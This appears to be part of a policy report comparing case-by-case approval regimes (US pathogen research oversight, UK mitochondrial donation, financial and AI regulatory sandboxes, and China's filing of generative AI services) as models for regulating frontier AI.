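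Fixed limits also need protection from the regulator that applies them. The FCC waived the 39% limit on broadcast ownership for Nexstar. Five months later it voted 2–1 to abolish the limit, despite objections that it lacked the power to do so, as Law360's *FCC Lifts 39% Broadcast Ownership Cap In Controversial Vote* reports. If Congress wants a risk ceiling for AI to bind the regulator, it should say who may change the ceiling and whether anyone may grant exceptions.

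The ABC case suggests that the law should also control when a regulator can reopen a decision. Fixed dates alone would be too rigid for AI, because a model may turn out to be dangerous a week after its release. The law could allow an early review when the regulator publishes evidence of a new risk, and let the company challenge that evidence quickly in court. The law could also require the regulator's leaders to hold a recorded vote on major decisions. At the FCC, challengers usually have to ask the full commission to review a staff decision before they can sue, so a merger can stay in place for months before a judge considers it.

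No legislature can list every benefit and danger of frontier AI in advance. The law could let the regulator add factors through a public rule that applies to every later applicant, but bar it from adding them while it is deciding one company's application.

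## Hazardous pathogen research and mitochondrial donation

Some scientists make viruses or bacteria more dangerous in the laboratory to learn how a pandemic might begin. People usually call this gain-of-function research, although the term also covers much harmless biology. Since 2014, the US government has tried several processes for deciding which of these projects to fund. Critics say these processes miss dangerous work and hide the reasons for decisions. In Britain, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) has since 2017 approved patients one at a time for mitochondrial donation, a fertility treatment that uses DNA from three people. The treatment was also controversial, but its approval process has attracted far less criticism.

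The British regime for mitochondrial donation is case-by-case approval in the full sense, because carrying out the treatment without permission is a crime. The American regime for hazardous pathogen research is a condition of federal funding, so a company that pays for its own experiments needs no approval under it, though other laws on dangerous pathogens still apply.

### The funding pause and the 2017 framework

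In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious. The pause ended in December 2017, when HHS adopted a framework for reviewing such projects individually before funding them.

The framework applied to "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". A potential pandemic pathogen is one that would probably spread widely among people and make many of them seriously ill, and it is enhanced if someone has made it more contagious or more harmful. Pathogens found in nature did not count as enhanced, however dangerous they were, according to the *Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight Framework* from ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness.

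A funding agency such as the National Institutes of Health (NIH) first judged a proposal's scientific merit. If the agency expected the project to create or use an enhanced pathogen, it sent the proposal to an HHS committee with members from several fields. The committee advised the agency, which made the final decision.

A project had to meet eight criteria. Most concerned matters such as sound science, a competent laboratory and responsible publication. The two most important were that the potential benefits to society justified the risks, and that no safer method would answer the same question equally well. Reviewers could consider harm to people outside the research and deliberate misuse of the results, both of which research ethics boards must leave out. Like those boards, they had no scale for comparing risk with benefit. They also judged each project separately, with no limit on the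 combined risk from all projects.

The criterion about safer methods is probably the easier one to apply. Reviewers may not know whether the chance of an accident is one in a thousand or one in a million, but they can often tell whether a weakened strain would work for the experiment.

### Projects that escaped review

The HHS committee reviewed only a handful of projects and allowed almost all of them to proceed, according to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025). The small number of reviews is more worrying than the high approval rate. Very little research may have been dangerous enough to qualify, or the trigger for review may have missed projects that were. Outsiders could not tell which, because agencies did not routinely publish their reasons for keeping a project out of review.

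To decide whether an experiment needed review, officials had to judge in advance whether it was likely to produce an enhanced pathogen, and experts could reasonably disagree about that. The agency making this decision had already judged the project worth funding, so it had an interest in avoiding a long review.

The most bitter dispute concerned an NIH grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology for research on bat coronaviruses. During the pause, NIH allowed the work to continue on condition that the researchers stop and report if a virus grew much faster than expected. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, describes informal discussions inside NIH about whether to allow the experiments. The group obtained the emails through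 a lawsuit.

After the Covid-19 pandemic began, senators and health officials argued about whether NIH had paid for gain-of-function research in Wuhan. Officials often meant the narrow category in the framework, while critics meant any experiment that made a virus more dangerous. NIH has said that the viruses in the experiments it funded were too distantly related to the pandemic virus to have become it. Even if NIH classified the work correctly, it did so in private and had to defend its decision years later to people who no longer trusted it.

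Tying oversight to funding created another gap. In 2022 Boston University said it had not needed to tell NIH about a contentious coronavirus experiment because the university had paid for it. NIH officials said they would have expected to hear about it first. An experiment is equally dangerous whoever pays for it, so a trigger based on funding will always miss some of the risk.

The Biden administration tried to clarify the boundary in a 2024 policy that covered more pathogens and required universities to screen their own research. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) gives the policy's starting date as May 2025. Reason points out that funding agencies would still have decided which experiments needed the stricter review.

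### The 2025 order and the 2026 policy

On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to start, President Trump signed an executive order that required a replacement within 120 days. In the meantime, according to a University of Maine notice, NIH had to end its support for dangerous gain-of-function research in certain foreign countries and suspend it elsewhere. The replacement arrived on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

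The United States Government's (2026) new policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". It lists seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more contagious, helping it resist treatment or recreating an extinct one. The ban covers research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of these outcomes. An agency may fund research that merely has the potential to produce such an outcome and such harm after an independent body has reviewed it.

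The policy doesn't specify how large a substantial risk is. It defines research as having the potential for an outcome if experts would expect that outcome with "non-trivial likelihood". A project with a 5% chance of producing a more contagious virus could therefore be reviewable or forbidden, depending on how an official interprets "substantial" and "non-trivial".

Under the 2017 framework, reviewers could approve a very dangerous project if its benefits were large enough. The new review body mainly has to confirm that a project falls outside the ban. However, a footnote to the definition of banned research says that officials should weigh a project's contribution to medicines and vaccines against the possible harm, so they may have to weigh benefits to determine whether the research is banned.

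Other parts of the policy deal with projects that escape review. Researchers must state in writing whether their work falls into either category, and their institution must certify the answer. The funding agency then checks it, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. A researcher or university that gives a false answer can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The 2017 framework included no comparable way to find out how many projects escaped review. But researchers who fear the penalty may abandon useful projects near the boundary.

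Universities that receive federal money must also report similar research they fund from other sources. Private companies without federal funding are only encouraged to follow the rules, because the government would need new legislation to bind them. Purely computational work is exempt from the ban unless it involves a foreign country or organisation of concern. The ban would therefore usually not cover an AI model that designs new pathogens until someone proposed to make one of them.

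ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* presents the policy as a "single, clear standard" that replaces several complex and subjective ones. Many scientists disagree. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that the vague wording worries even some who want tighter rules. In 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight, warns that it could prove either too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy's purpose is to discourage infectious disease research in general.

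The same report says 40 projects suspended in 2025 will remain on hold, about half of them related to tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so at least some of these suspensions probably amount to wrongful refusals, though nobody has formally refused the projects. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says the suspension will end once agencies have issued guidance and set up the review body. The body was due by 18 October 2026 and the guidance by 17 November. In September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* still listed the projects as paused, more than a year after the order. Once the body is working, it should give advice within 90 days where practicable, or 30 in urgent cases.

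### What Parliament decided first

Mitochondria supply cells with energy and carry a little DNA of their own, which children inherit only from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause blindness, heart failure or early death. In mitochondrial donation, specialists move the parents' main, or nuclear, DNA into a donor's egg or embryo with healthy mitochondria.

British law generally forbids anyone to start a pregnancy with an egg or embryo whose DNA has been altered. In 2008 Parliament gave ministers the power to propose an exception for serious mitochondrial disease, and in 2010 researchers at Newcastle University asked them to use it. The Department of Health's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Mitochondrial Donation) Regulations 2015* (2015) describes how an expert panel then reviewed the science three times between 2011 and 2014. The panel found no evidence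 that the techniques were unsafe, but wanted further experiments before any clinic used them. In 2012 the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority held a public consultation, which favoured allowing the treatment under careful regulation.

Public opinion was less settled than this might suggest. A later consultation on the draft rules drew 1,857 responses, 83% of which simply supported or opposed the treatment. Organised campaigns prompted many of these. MPs still approved the rules in February 2015, by 382 votes to 128. Law & Religion UK's *Mitochondrial donation approved in UK law* (2015) reports that the House of Lords rejected an attempt to block them by 280 votes to 48.

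Britain has regulated embryos in this way since 1990. The law lists the purposes for which the HFEA may license embryo research, requires applicants to show that their project needs embryos, and forbids growing them in the laboratory beyond 14 days. In 2016, for example, the HFEA allowed a London team to edit the genes of embryos for research, but it had no power to let the team use them to start a pregnancy, however strong the case.

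### Approval for each patient

The HFEA's *Introduction of new licensing and regulatory system for mitochondrial donation* (2015) sets out two stages of approval. A clinic must first obtain a licence for the technique, which requires an inspection and proof that a named embryologist is competent. It must then apply separately for each patient. The HFEA did not accept applications until December 2016, after another expert review. As of 2023, it had licensed only the Newcastle clinic, according to BioNews.

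The HFEA's Statutory Approvals Committee decides each patient's case. It must find a "particular risk" that the woman's eggs or embryos have faulty mitochondrial DNA, and a "significant risk" that a person with the fault would develop serious mitochondrial disease. It doesn't have to decide whether mitochondrial donation is good for society, because Parliament has already decided that.

This makes the committee's task much easier than the American reviewers'. It can rely on a woman's test results, her family history and what doctors know about the disease. "Significant" and "serious" still call for judgement, since some of the faults cause blindness in some carriers and no illness in others. Members work through set questions in decision trees published by the HFEA (2025) and must give reasons. They can refuse an application or adjourn it to ask for more information.

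According to Newcastle Hospitals, the HFEA also limits the treatment to women who are unlikely to benefit from embryo testing, in which doctors choose an embryo with few faulty mitochondria and don't need a donor. The rule serves much the same purpose as the American requirement to consider safer methods.

McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues (2025) report the results of the Newcastle programme in *Mitochondrial Donation within a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease*. Doctors had referred 196 women. The HFEA had approved all 32 applications it had decided, and four were pending. Eight children had been born and one more pregnancy was under way. By July 2025, the HFEA had approved 35 patients, or between four and five a year, fewer than the ten to 20 a year that researchers had predicted before the vote.

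The committee has never refused an application, but the clinic filtered the cases before they reached it. Of the women the clinic referred for reproductive treatment, 36 were offered embryo testing instead, and many others dropped out because of their health, age or own wishes. The approval record is therefore consistent with either careful review or too much trust in a single experienced clinic.

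A minister's answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *IVF* (2021), gives the dates for 26 approvals between 2017 and 2021. The median wait was about 104 days, with a range of 52 to 413, and seven patients waited more than seven months. These delays matter because fertility treatment becomes less likely to work as a woman gets older. The committee still meets monthly, according to the HFEA (2026), so it could probably handle more cases, but its record gives little evidence of how it would cope with hundreds.

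All eight children were healthy at birth, and their levels of faulty mitochondrial DNA were either undetectable or too low to be likely to cause disease. One later had a heart rhythm disorder that responded to treatment, and another had a mild form of epilepsy that went away. McFarland and colleagues could not tell whether the procedure had caused either condition. The oldest child was five, so it is too early to rule out problems later in life.

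### Why the British regime met less resistance

The American committee reviewed even fewer cases than the British one, so low volume cannot explain the difference. The small number of reviews raised suspicion in the United States, whereas in Britain everyone knew that each treatment needed approval, so a low number meant only that few women wanted or qualified for it.

**Independence.** The HFEA does not pay for the treatments it approves, whereas NIH decided whether projects it funded needed further review. This probably explains some of the distrust. But independence would not have settled what counted as an enhanced pathogen. The 2026 policy promised an independent body, and scientists still criticised it, mainly for its wording. The HFEA's independence is also limited, because all its mitochondrial donation cases came from the clinic whose university colleagues had asked for the law to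 change.

The HFEA publishes its decisions, with some details removed to protect patients, as its *Mitochondrial donation treatment* notes, so anyone can check the reasons it gave. It has been less open about results. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Media coverage of mitochondrial DNA transfer techniques in the UK* (2023), the first births became public through a Guardian freedom of information request. The regime survived this, perhaps because people already knew who could receive the treatment and why. The 2026 American policy requires an annual public report on the review body's advice, but that is less useful than a published reason for each decision.

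**A clear trigger** seems to matter more. A clinic knows when it is about to perform mitochondrial donation, while a virologist may not know whether an experiment will make a virus more dangerous. Another American programme, the Federal Select Agent Program, helps separate the effect of a clear trigger from that of the hazard, because it also covers dangerous pathogens. It regulates laboratories that hold pathogens and toxins on a published list, whoever funds them, and requires advance approval for certain experiments. It has had serious failures, including an army laboratory's shipments of live anthrax, which went on for years before they were discovered in 2015. But people have argued much less about whether the programme covered a laboratory. A list can miss a new pathogen, however, which is why the 2026 policy defines danger by its effects instead.

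**A prior decision by the legislature** Opponents of mitochondrial donation lost an open vote, and the rules have stayed in force since 2015. US officials wrote the pathogen review rules without a comparable vote, and successive administrations replaced them. The *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), a bill that reached the Senate floor in September 2025, would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board. A board set up by law would be harder for a president to abolish, but if Congress also gave it a vague definition to apply, the same arguments would continue at the board.

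Parliament's decision also limited what clinics could use the technique for. According to *线粒体替代疗法安全性引发争议* (刘, 2026), which reports an investigation by *Nature*, clinics in several other countries sell it to women with ordinary fertility problems. The evidence that it helps them is thin, and one study covered only 25 people and had no control group. A British clinic could not offer it for this purpose without a change in the law, so the HFEA does not have to resist applications from companies promoting a profitable new use.

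If mitochondrial donation goes wrong, it mainly harms a child whose parents chose the treatment after medical advice. The harm may also reach later generations, because four of the eight children born through the treatment are girls and could pass the donor's mitochondria to their own children. But it would spread slowly within families, and doctors can stop offering the treatment if they find a problem. A pathogen that escapes from a laboratory, by contrast, could kill people in countries that had no say in the research.

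Two regimes are too few to measure how much each difference contributed, and some of the differences depend on each other. Parliament could write a clear rule partly because it was considering one treatment for one group of diseases. The chemistry model has many uses and could harm people far from its customers, so it more closely resembles pathogen research. A legislature could limit it to drug discovery in approved laboratories and require a licence for each laboratory. But if the company also wanted to sell it as a general assistant, the regulator would again have to make an open-ended judgement about what people might do with it.

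## Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tests a new product under a regulator's supervision for a limited time, while the regulator relaxes some rules or explains how they apply. The regulator can see how the product works for a few customers before deciding whether the firm may sell it to everyone. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, announced the first sandbox in 2015. By 2021 there were 73 sandboxes in 57 countries, according to *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022).

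Firms enter a sandbox voluntarily, and a firm that the regulator turns away can usually still seek permission in the ordinary way, so a sandbox doesn't replace approval. But the regulator must judge projects one at a time, often on whether they would benefit the public.

### The British model, step by step

The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* set five conditions for entry. A start-up with an AI system that advises people on paying off their debts, for example, would qualify only if the system fell within the FCA's remit and served the UK market, was genuinely new, and benefited consumers. The start-up would also have to be ready to test the system and need the sandbox to do so.

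To meet the consumer benefit condition, the start-up must explain how its adviser improves on existing services and how it will protect customers from bad advice. Lower prices, higher quality and better security count in its favour. Possible harm to consumers, markets or the financial system counts against it, as does helping people get around regulations or taxes. The FCA publishes no weights for these factors. It also treats easier market entry as a sign of consumer benefit, although customers gain only if the competition lowers prices or improves services.

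The FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* describes a two-stage process. FCA staff first check whether the application meets the criteria, which should take two to three weeks. A panel of senior staff then considers it in detail and aims to decide within another eight to twelve weeks. The FCA gives no detailed feedback to firms that fail the first check, and no applicant can appeal.

If the panel accepts the start-up, a case officer helps it prepare the test. The start-up still needs legal authorisation to give debt advice, because the sandbox does not exempt it from financial law. The FCA can grant a restricted authorisation that covers only the agreed test, which normally lasts about six months. The start-up then has three months to report its results, and it can ask the FCA to lift the restrictions. The FCA makes this second decision with evidence from real customers.

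The table uses figures that the FCA (2026) released in response to a freedom of information request.

| Period | Applications | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven cohorts, 2016–2021 | 501 | 166 | 33% |
| After the cohorts, to December 2022 | 77 | 2 | 3% |
| January to December 2023 | 51 | 4 | 8% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 52 | 16 | 31% |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 142 | 14 | 10% |

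The more recent shares may be slightly too low, because some applications were still awaiting a decision. Even so, applications nearly tripled in the last year while the number of accepted firms hardly changed, which suggests the FCA has a fairly fixed number of places. The FCA's *Theme 4* attributes the lower rate to the higher volume and to firms using other kinds of support. The most common reasons for declining applications were that the firm did not need support and that the product was not new enough. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how strictly the FCA applies its consumer benefit test.

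### Better firms or a better start?

In the sandbox's first year, 41 firms began tests. Financial Reporter's *90% of FCA's Sandbox firms heading towards launch* reports that about 90% of those that finished were preparing to go to market. But many of them might have launched anyway, because the FCA had chosen firms with a clear plan and the resources to carry it out.

Economists, most of them at the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, tried to separate the two effects. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) tracked how much capital British financial technology firms raised between 2014 and mid-2019. It compared firms in the early cohorts with firms that entered later. Because both groups eventually passed the FCA's selection, this comparison removes much of the difference between accepted and rejected applicants. Over the two years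 after entry, sandbox firms raised about 15% more capital than they otherwise would have, or roughly $700,000. Their chance of raising any capital rose by half. A second comparison, with firms outside the sandbox that were similar in age, industry and location, gave almost the same result.

The increase was largest in the first two quarters after entry and was small and statistically insignificant by the fourth. Cornelli and colleagues infer that investors treated acceptance as a certificate of quality, since gradual improvement in the firms would have attracted money more slowly. The effect was also larger for small and young firms, which investors find harder to assess. Firms whose chief executives had a background in financial law gained less, presumably because they needed less help from a case officer. The journal version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), also reports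 that entry improved firms' survival and increased their patenting.

Hellmann and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the firms. They compared each sandbox firm with a start-up from the same industry and founding year that had not taken part. The sandbox firms did better than the other start-ups, but they did no better after entering than before. This suggests that the FCA picked stronger firms, or that stronger firms applied, and that the sandbox itself added little.

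Both studies could be right. Hellmann and colleagues looked at up to three years on either side of entry, so a six-month burst of funding might not show up. Their fundraising comparison also included only 38 sandbox firms, too few to rule out a modest benefit. Cornelli and colleagues had more data and a better comparison group, but they acknowledge that firms did not enter at random. The FCA may have admitted firms when they were about to grow, although the team found no sign of different trends beforehand. With far more applicants than places, the FCA could choose by lottery among those that qualify, giving researchers a much cleaner comparison.

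Neither study measured whether customers were better off. Cornelli and colleagues say it was too early to assess the effects on consumers or financial stability. The best evidence on the best-known sandbox is therefore about funding for firms, which is only a small part of the public interest.

### The EU's AI sandboxes

The EU's AI Act requires each member state to set up or join at least one AI sandbox. Under Article 57 (reproduced as amended in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*), a developer and a national authority agree on a plan for building and testing an AI system before it goes on sale. The authority advises the developer and watches for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If the developer cannot reduce a significant risk, the authority can suspend the test.

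The developer remains liable for any damage to other people. But if it keeps to the plan and follows the authority's advice in good faith, authorities cannot fine it for breaching the Act. This removes one reason for a developer to hide problems from the authority. It could also protect a careless developer that followed the authority's bad advice.

At the end, the authority writes a report on the tests and their results. The developer can use the report in its conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, and the assessors must take it "positively into account". An authority that has spent months helping a company may find it awkward to write an unfavourable report. The Act adds to the pressure to write a favourable one by requiring authorities to use their discretion in the sandbox to support innovation.

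Data protection law often prevents developers from reusing personal data that people supplied for another purpose. Article 59 of the AI Act makes an exception for sandbox projects that protect a substantial public interest. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 59* lists the eligible areas, which include public health, the environment, energy, transport and public services.

For example, a hospital might want to use old patient records to train a system that detects sepsis. It could do so only if it needed the data to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and anonymised or synthetic data would not work. It would have to keep the records in an isolated environment and delete them afterwards, and it could not use them to make decisions about the patients. The authority must publish a short summary of the project.

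Article 59 is more specific than the FCC's public interest standard because it names the benefits that count, but it doesn't require anyone to estimate their size. A slightly better system for scheduling repairs at a public office and a cure for a common disease could both qualify under the same conditions.

**Tests outside a sandbox.** Article 60 also lets developers test certain high-risk systems in the real world without joining a sandbox. They must submit a plan to the national authority and wait for approval. According to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.60*, they can treat 30 days of silence as approval unless national law requires an explicit answer. US drug trials work similarly. The rule prevents a slow authority from blocking tests, but a test may go ahead without anyone at the authority having read the plan if its staff are overworked.

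According to RGPD's *Article 46*, a national authority may allow a particular high-risk system onto its market before the conformity assessment is complete. The reasons must be exceptional and concern public security, life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructure assets. During an epidemic, for example, an authority might let hospitals adopt a system that identifies the patients most likely to need intensive care.

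This is a narrow form of case-by-case approval on public interest grounds. The permission is temporary, and the developer must still finish the assessment without undue delay. The authority must also conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements. A large public benefit can therefore justify approval before the assessment is finished, but not approval of a system that the authority believes would fail it.

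### The 2026 changes and the slow start

The AI Act originally required national sandboxes to be running by 2 August 2026. A few days before that deadline, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to give member states until 2 August 2027. It also lets developers put their sandbox and real-world tests in a single plan, and extends real-world testing outside sandboxes to AI in products such as medical devices. Member states may also allow such tests for AI in products such as cars and aircraft, which have their own safety laws.

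The new law also allows the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI, to open an EU-level sandbox. It would mainly take systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, with priority for smaller firms. The law firm CMS noted at the proposal stage that the Office was due to run the sandbox from 2028, but the final text says only that the Office "may" create one. A company could use it to test a chemistry assistant, but the rules describe only a trial of the assistant, not a decision on whether to train or release the underlying model.

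The new timetable leaves little time for learning. Duties for most stand-alone high-risk systems begin on 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). A sandbox that opens at the August deadline would have four months to help developers prepare, which is shorter than a typical FCA test. Article 46 will also have little use until those duties begin, because developers will not need an exception from a check they do not yet have to complete.

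Spain was the only member state with a working AI sandbox in August 2025, according to research cited by Marcelin (2026) in the European Parliament briefing *AI regulatory sandboxes*. Five others were setting theirs up, and 16 had not announced any plans. Spain's sandbox began with 12 high-risk systems, and in December 2025 the Spanish authority published guidelines for other developers based on this experience. The guidelines are the clearest result so far and may save many companies time, but they do not show whether the 12 systems became safer. Germany is less advanced. Bundesnetzagentur's *AI regulatory sandboxes* describes a pilot that simulates a sandbox.

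Marcelin warns that differences in staff and money could lead to uneven standards, and that developers might seek out the most lenient sandbox. The same could happen with ethics boards, but the consequences could be larger with sandboxes, because a system that passes its conformity assessment in one member state can generally be sold in all of them. The Commission is supposed to adopt common rules. It published a draft in December 2025 but had not adopted a final version by April 2026, so countries were designing their sandboxes without final rules.

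### Utah, Texas and a federal bill

US states have experimented with a more case-by-case approach. Under a 2024 law, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement" with a company. The agreement may reduce fines or give the company time to correct a violation before the state penalises it. The company must show that its technology could bring consumers substantial benefits that may outweigh the risks of looser enforcement. It must also have a plan to monitor those risks, and it must limit the size and length of the trial. These requirements are much closer to a public interest test than anything in Article 57.

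Utah's first agreement was with ElizaChat, which was developing a mental health chatbot for teenagers. If the chatbot did work that requires a professional licence, the company would have 30 days to fix the problem. In 2025 Utah passed a law on mental health chatbots that restricts the sale of users' data and requires the chatbots to disclose that they are not human. This is a plausible case of a regulator learning and then acting, since the office had studied these products in detail. The law was probably based more on the office's wider research than on results from ElizaChat, because it came only a few months after the agreement.

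In January 2026, Utah announced a bolder agreement allowing the company Doctronic to use AI to renew prescriptions without a doctor deciding each case. The programme covers about 190 common medicines and excludes controlled drugs such as opioids. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine.

That review should catch common errors but may miss rare ones. If the system made a dangerous mistake in one in every 1,000 renewals, there would be about a 78% chance that the first 250 contained none (0.999^250). If it made one in every 100, that chance would fall to about 8%. So Utah also needs good reporting after the doctors stop checking every case.

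**Texas** created a larger programme in a 2025 law that took effect on 1 January 2026. A company can test an AI system for up to 36 months without some of the licences or permissions it would normally need. It must submit a benefit assessment covering effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, and then report every quarter. The state cannot waive the law's core prohibitions, such as its ban on AI designed to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. No company can complete a 36-month test before 2029, so there is little evidence yet on how well the programme works.

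Senator Ted Cruz proposed a federal regulatory sandbox for AI in September 2025. Under the SANDBOX Act, AI companies could ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify federal regulations that hinder their work. Each waiver would last two years, and renewals could extend it to ten. The company would have to explain the benefits and how it would deal with risks to health, safety, consumers and the economy. The agency responsible for the regulation would review the request, but the White House office could overrule a refusal.

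Ten years is a long time for an experiment, and a company that had relied on a waiver for most of a decade would be hard to bring back under the original rule. The power to overrule agencies would also give the White House a direct say in individual companies' cases. The disputes over FDA vouchers and broadcast licences show why that could lead to political control, even if most waivers were sensible. Supporters can reply that agencies have little reason to relax their own rules, and that an outside office may notice when a rule written long before AI no longer makes sense.

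### Favouritism and learning

Sandboxes give some firms help that their competitors do not get. Firms that the FCA accepts are given a case officer and, on Cornelli and colleagues' estimates, raise more funding as a result, while about nine in ten recent applicants got neither benefit. The FCA tries to limit the unfairness by favouring firms that could not easily manage alone. By that standard, a frontier AI developer with a large legal department should have a weak claim to a place.

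There is also some evidence that competitors benefit. Hellmann and colleagues found that after one start-up entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in the same industry and raised more money. They suggest that others can copy an approach once a regulator has accepted it. For instance, after the FCA agreed that a crowdfunding platform could check investors' knowledge with short online quizzes, later platforms knew they could probably do the same. However, the FCA may have chosen firms from industries that were about to grow, so the sandbox may not have caused all of this growth.

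The implied seal of approval is harder to avoid. The FCA discourages applications from firms that mainly want an endorsement, but investors seem to treat entry as one anyway. Customers might make the same mistake, since a debt adviser advertised as "tested with the FCA" would sound safer than one without that label, even if the test had only just begun. The EU's exit reports go further by giving developers official documents that count in their favour.

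Regulators learn from sandboxes, but outsiders often cannot tell what they learned. The FCA keeps proposals confidential. In the EU, an exit report becomes public only if both the developer and the authority agree. Authorities must publish annual reports, or summaries of them, which should help others avoid repeating mistakes. But without details of individual cases, outsiders cannot check whether similar applicants received similar treatment. A better rule would require authorities to publish each test's results after a delay, with trade secrets removed.

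Sandboxes are also limited in scale. The FCA accepted just over 200 firms in its sandbox's first ten years. That is enough to learn about unusual products and find rules that need changing, but the sandbox works because most firms never use it, and it accepts far too few to be the main route to market.

### Which harms a sandbox can contain

Kaivanto compares the regulator's options to traffic lights. Red means refusing a product, green means approving it, and amber means waiting and watching. A sandbox suits the amber option only if it keeps the damage from a mistake low, which depends on the type of harm.

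The debt adviser is a good candidate for a sandbox. If it gives bad advice to 300 customers, the FCA can stop the test and the firm can compensate them. The harm falls on people the firm can identify, it is mostly financial, and much of it should be visible within six months. Tests of medical software can also work if doctors check the results before patients act on them.

Slow harms are harder to contain. A teenager might become dependent on a mental health chatbot only after a year, when the test is over. Other problems appear only when many people use the same product. If 300 people follow the same investment advice, prices will barely move, but if three million do, they could all sell at once and cause a crash. A longer test may reveal the teenager's dependence, but a small test cannot reproduce a crash that requires millions of users.

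A sandbox offers the least protection when the harm from one mistake can spread beyond the test. If a user persuades the chemistry model to explain how to make a nerve agent, the user keeps that knowledge even if the test is suspended. For these risks, the regulator needs strong evidence before the test starts.

Sandboxes also depend on firms having a reason to join. A company joins because a rule blocks its product or because it wants to know how the rule applies. If no law restricts a developer's internal use of a powerful model, the developer gains little from asking a regulator to supervise that use.

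## China's approval of generative AI services

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public in mainland China must first get a filing number from the national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The CAC had cleared 1,245 services by 31 October 2026, according to its *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Filing is the main route to market, unlike a sandbox, so China has a long record of deciding on chatbots one at a time.

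### How filing became permission

The legal basis is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued with six other agencies. Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. In practice, this covers nearly every public chatbot and image generator.

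Article 17 does not explicitly require a provider to wait for an answer. It uses the filing procedure from 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which gave companies ten working days after launch to file. The April 2023 *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* would have required companies to submit the security assessment before serving the public, but the final text dropped that wording.

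Officials began testing models before launch. The pseudonymous writer Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers in spring 2024 for *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, which describes a second, much harder filing procedure that the CAC set up for generative AI alongside the old one. Scholars disagreed about how strict it was. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that many firms only had to register their assessments with local CAC offices. Matt Sheehan thought the procedure was closer to licensing, because the CAC withheld its acceptance until it was satisfied with a model.

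Later enforcement supports Sheehan. *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南* (2026), a Chinese compliance guide, lists several cases from 2025. A face-swapping app was removed from app stores because its maker had skipped the security assessment. Officials in Jiangsu found 50 websites and 42 apps without the required filing or registration, and gave their operators a deadline to complete it. In Shanghai, the regulator opened cases against three websites that had put AI features back online without clearance. App stores also help enforce the rule. The law firm Han Kun (2023) reports that a leading store removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps in July 2023 because they lacked permits.

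A regulator can turn a notification requirement into an approval requirement by refusing to accept the notice. In China, this required no new legislation, but it left companies unsure what to expect. According to Bit Wise, the procedure differed from one company to the next and could change within three months.

### From the province to Beijing

A company starts its application at the CAC's office in its province. *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, an official guide for companies in Guangzhou, sets out the steps. The company collects a form, tests its model, and submits its documents along with test accounts for officials. The documents include the safety assessment, the user agreement, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. In Guangdong, according to the compliance guide, officials get ten accounts with the safety filters on and ten with them off,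 so they can see how the model behaves without them.

Provincial officials review the documents and test the model. If it fails, they tell the company what to change, and the company can resubmit. If it passes, the file goes to the national CAC, which brings in experts, consults the industry ministry and the police, and tests the model again. A company that fails at this stage must start the filing again, while one that passes must display its filing number in its product.

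One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, because it can always adjust its model and try again. But some companies may repeat this for a long time. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot calculate a refusal rate.

The provinces also review models differently. Beijing's officials test a model in person before they give the company the main form, and some provinces expect more than the usual 10,000 blocked keywords. The national review may even out the results, but the CAC doesn't publish reasons for its decisions that would show whether it does.

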